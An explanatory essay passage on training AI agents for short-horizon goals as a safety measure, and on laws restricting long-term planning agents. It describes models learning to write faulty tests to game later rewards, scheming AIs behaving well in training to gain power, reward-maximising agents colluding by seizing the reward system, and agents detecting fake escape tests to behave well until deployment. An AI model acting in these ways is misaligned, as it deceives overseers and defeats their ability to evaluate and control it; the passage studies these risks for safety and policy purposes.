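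Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment tests the sixth premise almost directly. Barak and Edelman imagined a coding AI that also writes the tests for its own later work. They argued that it would not write a faulty test now to score better later, because its training rewards each task separately. In the experiment, models trained one step at a time did not learn this trick, while models with ordinary training did. The argument therefore holds as long as developers keep rewarding each task separately.

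### Work that needs no long-term goals

Far-sighted training would be easier to avoid if the most important work didn't need it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates a roughly 25 per cent probability that an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later. His estimate is for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has trained on varied, long, real-world tasks.

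Carlsmith thinks much of the research needed to make AI safe could come from short-horizon systems. These systems could write papers, run brief experiments, look for bugs and test security, with people and other AIs judging the results over fairly short periods. People would remain responsible for thinking about long-term effects.

Carlsmith extends the argument to goals that people can't reach by themselves. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask for the next step from an AI that optimises only for the reward you give that suggestion. If you can recognise good steps when you see them, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. If you are a poor judge, he expects you to get plans that look good and fail, which is bad but much better than plans designed to take power from you.

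Carlsmith accepts that there are several ways for this to go wrong:

- Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check.
- Developers may not be able to control which goals a system learns.
- Someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one.
- Developers who train for long-term goals directly may get better results.

He also notes that developers already want AIs to care about the future to some extent. For example, a chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years.

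Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to train models for long-term performance. The first uses long *episodes*, where an episode is the period over which results affect the training. If episodes last a month, training penalises a model for ignoring what happens in week three. It doesn't directly push the model to care about anything after the month ends, and it penalises the model for giving up reward within the month to gain something later. Carlsmith still thinks long episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about distant consequences.

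The second way uses short episodes and rewards behaviour that seems likely to bring about a long-term result, such as a company's profit in three years. A developer can't wait three years for each piece of feedback, so this method becomes more attractive as the goal gets more distant. The model might learn to pursue the profit itself, in which case the short episode doesn't limit how far ahead it plans. The evaluator also can't see the outcome, and may fail to distinguish a model that pursues the company's success from one that does so regardless of the harm to others.

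The same problem could arise with MONA's approval rewards. An agent trained on them might learn to pursue the distant result that a rating predicts rather than the rating itself, and a good evaluator would reward both kinds of agent equally.

### The limits of the overseer

Even if short-sighted agents stay short-sighted, their ability may depend on the person they learn from. This objection is common in debates about *prosaic alignment*, the attempt to make AI safe using methods much like today's.

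The question is simplest for agents that imitate people. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, said in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that such an agent might need superhuman ability to predict exactly what a person would write, but its actions would be only about as effective as that person's. Cohen regards this as an advantage because imitations of people overseeing other imitations would work much like an ordinary organisation, whereas agents that maximise reward could collude if one seized control of the reward system and gave all the others the maximum reward.

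Critics think this leaves a dilemma. A system can't reliably bring about a distant result unless some part of it reasons about distant results. If the imitated person or group can't do that reasoning, the agent will be too weak. If they can, the agent has to copy the reasoning and any tendency to deceive that comes with it, and copying errors may add new dangers. Supporters reply that an agent can reason about the future without preferring any particular outcome, and that it would have no motive to deceive as long as the people it copied wouldn't deceive. But they mostly accept that plain imitation would be too weak, and look for more ambitious targets that are still safe.

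How much the limit matters depends on the method and the project. Imitation limits an agent to steps the overseer would have taken, while approval limits it to steps the overseer can recognise as good. If a project consists of a hundred ordinary steps, both limits may matter little, and many fast copies of a competent engineer could finish it quickly. If the project depends on one idea that no overseer would think of or recognise, extra copies won't help.

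### Who bears the cost

A developer that accepts these drawbacks alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Cohen has proposed *boxed myopic AI*, in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and is built to maximize only its reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect that reward. He thinks it could be built but admits it would be inconvenient for any business that needs constant contact with the economy.

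Competition discourages developers from restricting their agents. Suppose two developers share a profit of 100. They split it equally if they make the same choice, but if only one restricts its agents, that developer gets just 30. Restricting agents costs a developer 5. If a developer doesn't restrict its agents, the resulting accidents cost both developers an average of 8 each.

| Payoff to the first developer | Second restricts | Second doesn't |
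|---|---|---|
| First restricts | 45 | 17 |
| First doesn't | 62 | 34 |

Each developer gains 17 by dropping the restriction, whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 34 each. Under a shared rule, each would get 45. A fine of more than 17 would deter violations if inspectors caught all of them, but it would have to exceed 34 if they caught only half.

Restricting agents still has drawbacks under a shared rule, and developers the rule doesn't cover can gain from ignoring the restriction. Axios's *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes this problem for the United States, where slowing domestic companies risks giving China an advantage. The problem is smaller if Barak and Edelman are right that long-term planning adds little, because a country that forbids it would then give up little even if others don't follow.

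### Restricting long-term planners by law

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes restricting *long-term planning agents*, which are algorithms designed to prefer plans that better serve a goal over a long time horizon. Governments would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

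The case for a ban instead of a safety test is that no test would be valid. Evaluators can't give a dangerous agent a real chance to escape human control, because it might succeed. If they gave it a fake chance, an agent that recognised the fake would behave well until deployment. In the interview, Cohen warned that years of successful tests on weaker agents would be no evidence of how the first agent able to recognise a test would behave.

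Deciding which agents are capable enough to ban is harder. Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control and estimating how much computing power it would take to train an agent with those abilities. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt. He accepts that the rule would also stop some harmless systems. Today's chatbots would be hard to classify because they get most of their ability from imitating human text but have also had some reinforcement learning.

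*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) agrees about the danger but objects to using training compute as the measure. An agent can gain much of its planning ability from computation after training, by searching through possible plans while it works. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators may treat sequences of T actions as low-risk and allow them if experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

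One advantage of such a limit is that an agent's actions are easier to count than its goals are to discover. But risk may not rise smoothly with length. If a harmful plan takes 11 actions, even a perfect record on sequences of ten would not reveal it. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one action, and whether to count each agent's actions separately or add them together. Each of Meyerson and colleagues' agents made a single move, but the system made more than a million without human approval. The ten-part project would satisfy a limit of ten under either count, because a person reviews the work after every ten steps.

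Existing law mostly still relies on training compute. As Osogami describes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must meet extra obligations such as providing technical documentation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also focused on training compute, but President Trump repealed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes, such as cyberattacks causing half a billion dollars of damage. Cohen said the bill wasn't really about loss of control.

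None of these measures limits how far ahead an agent may plan. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, exceeds the EU threshold because training it took an estimated 4 × 10²⁵ operations, although most of that training only taught it to predict the next token. A smaller model that searches through long plans while it runs could stay below the threshold.
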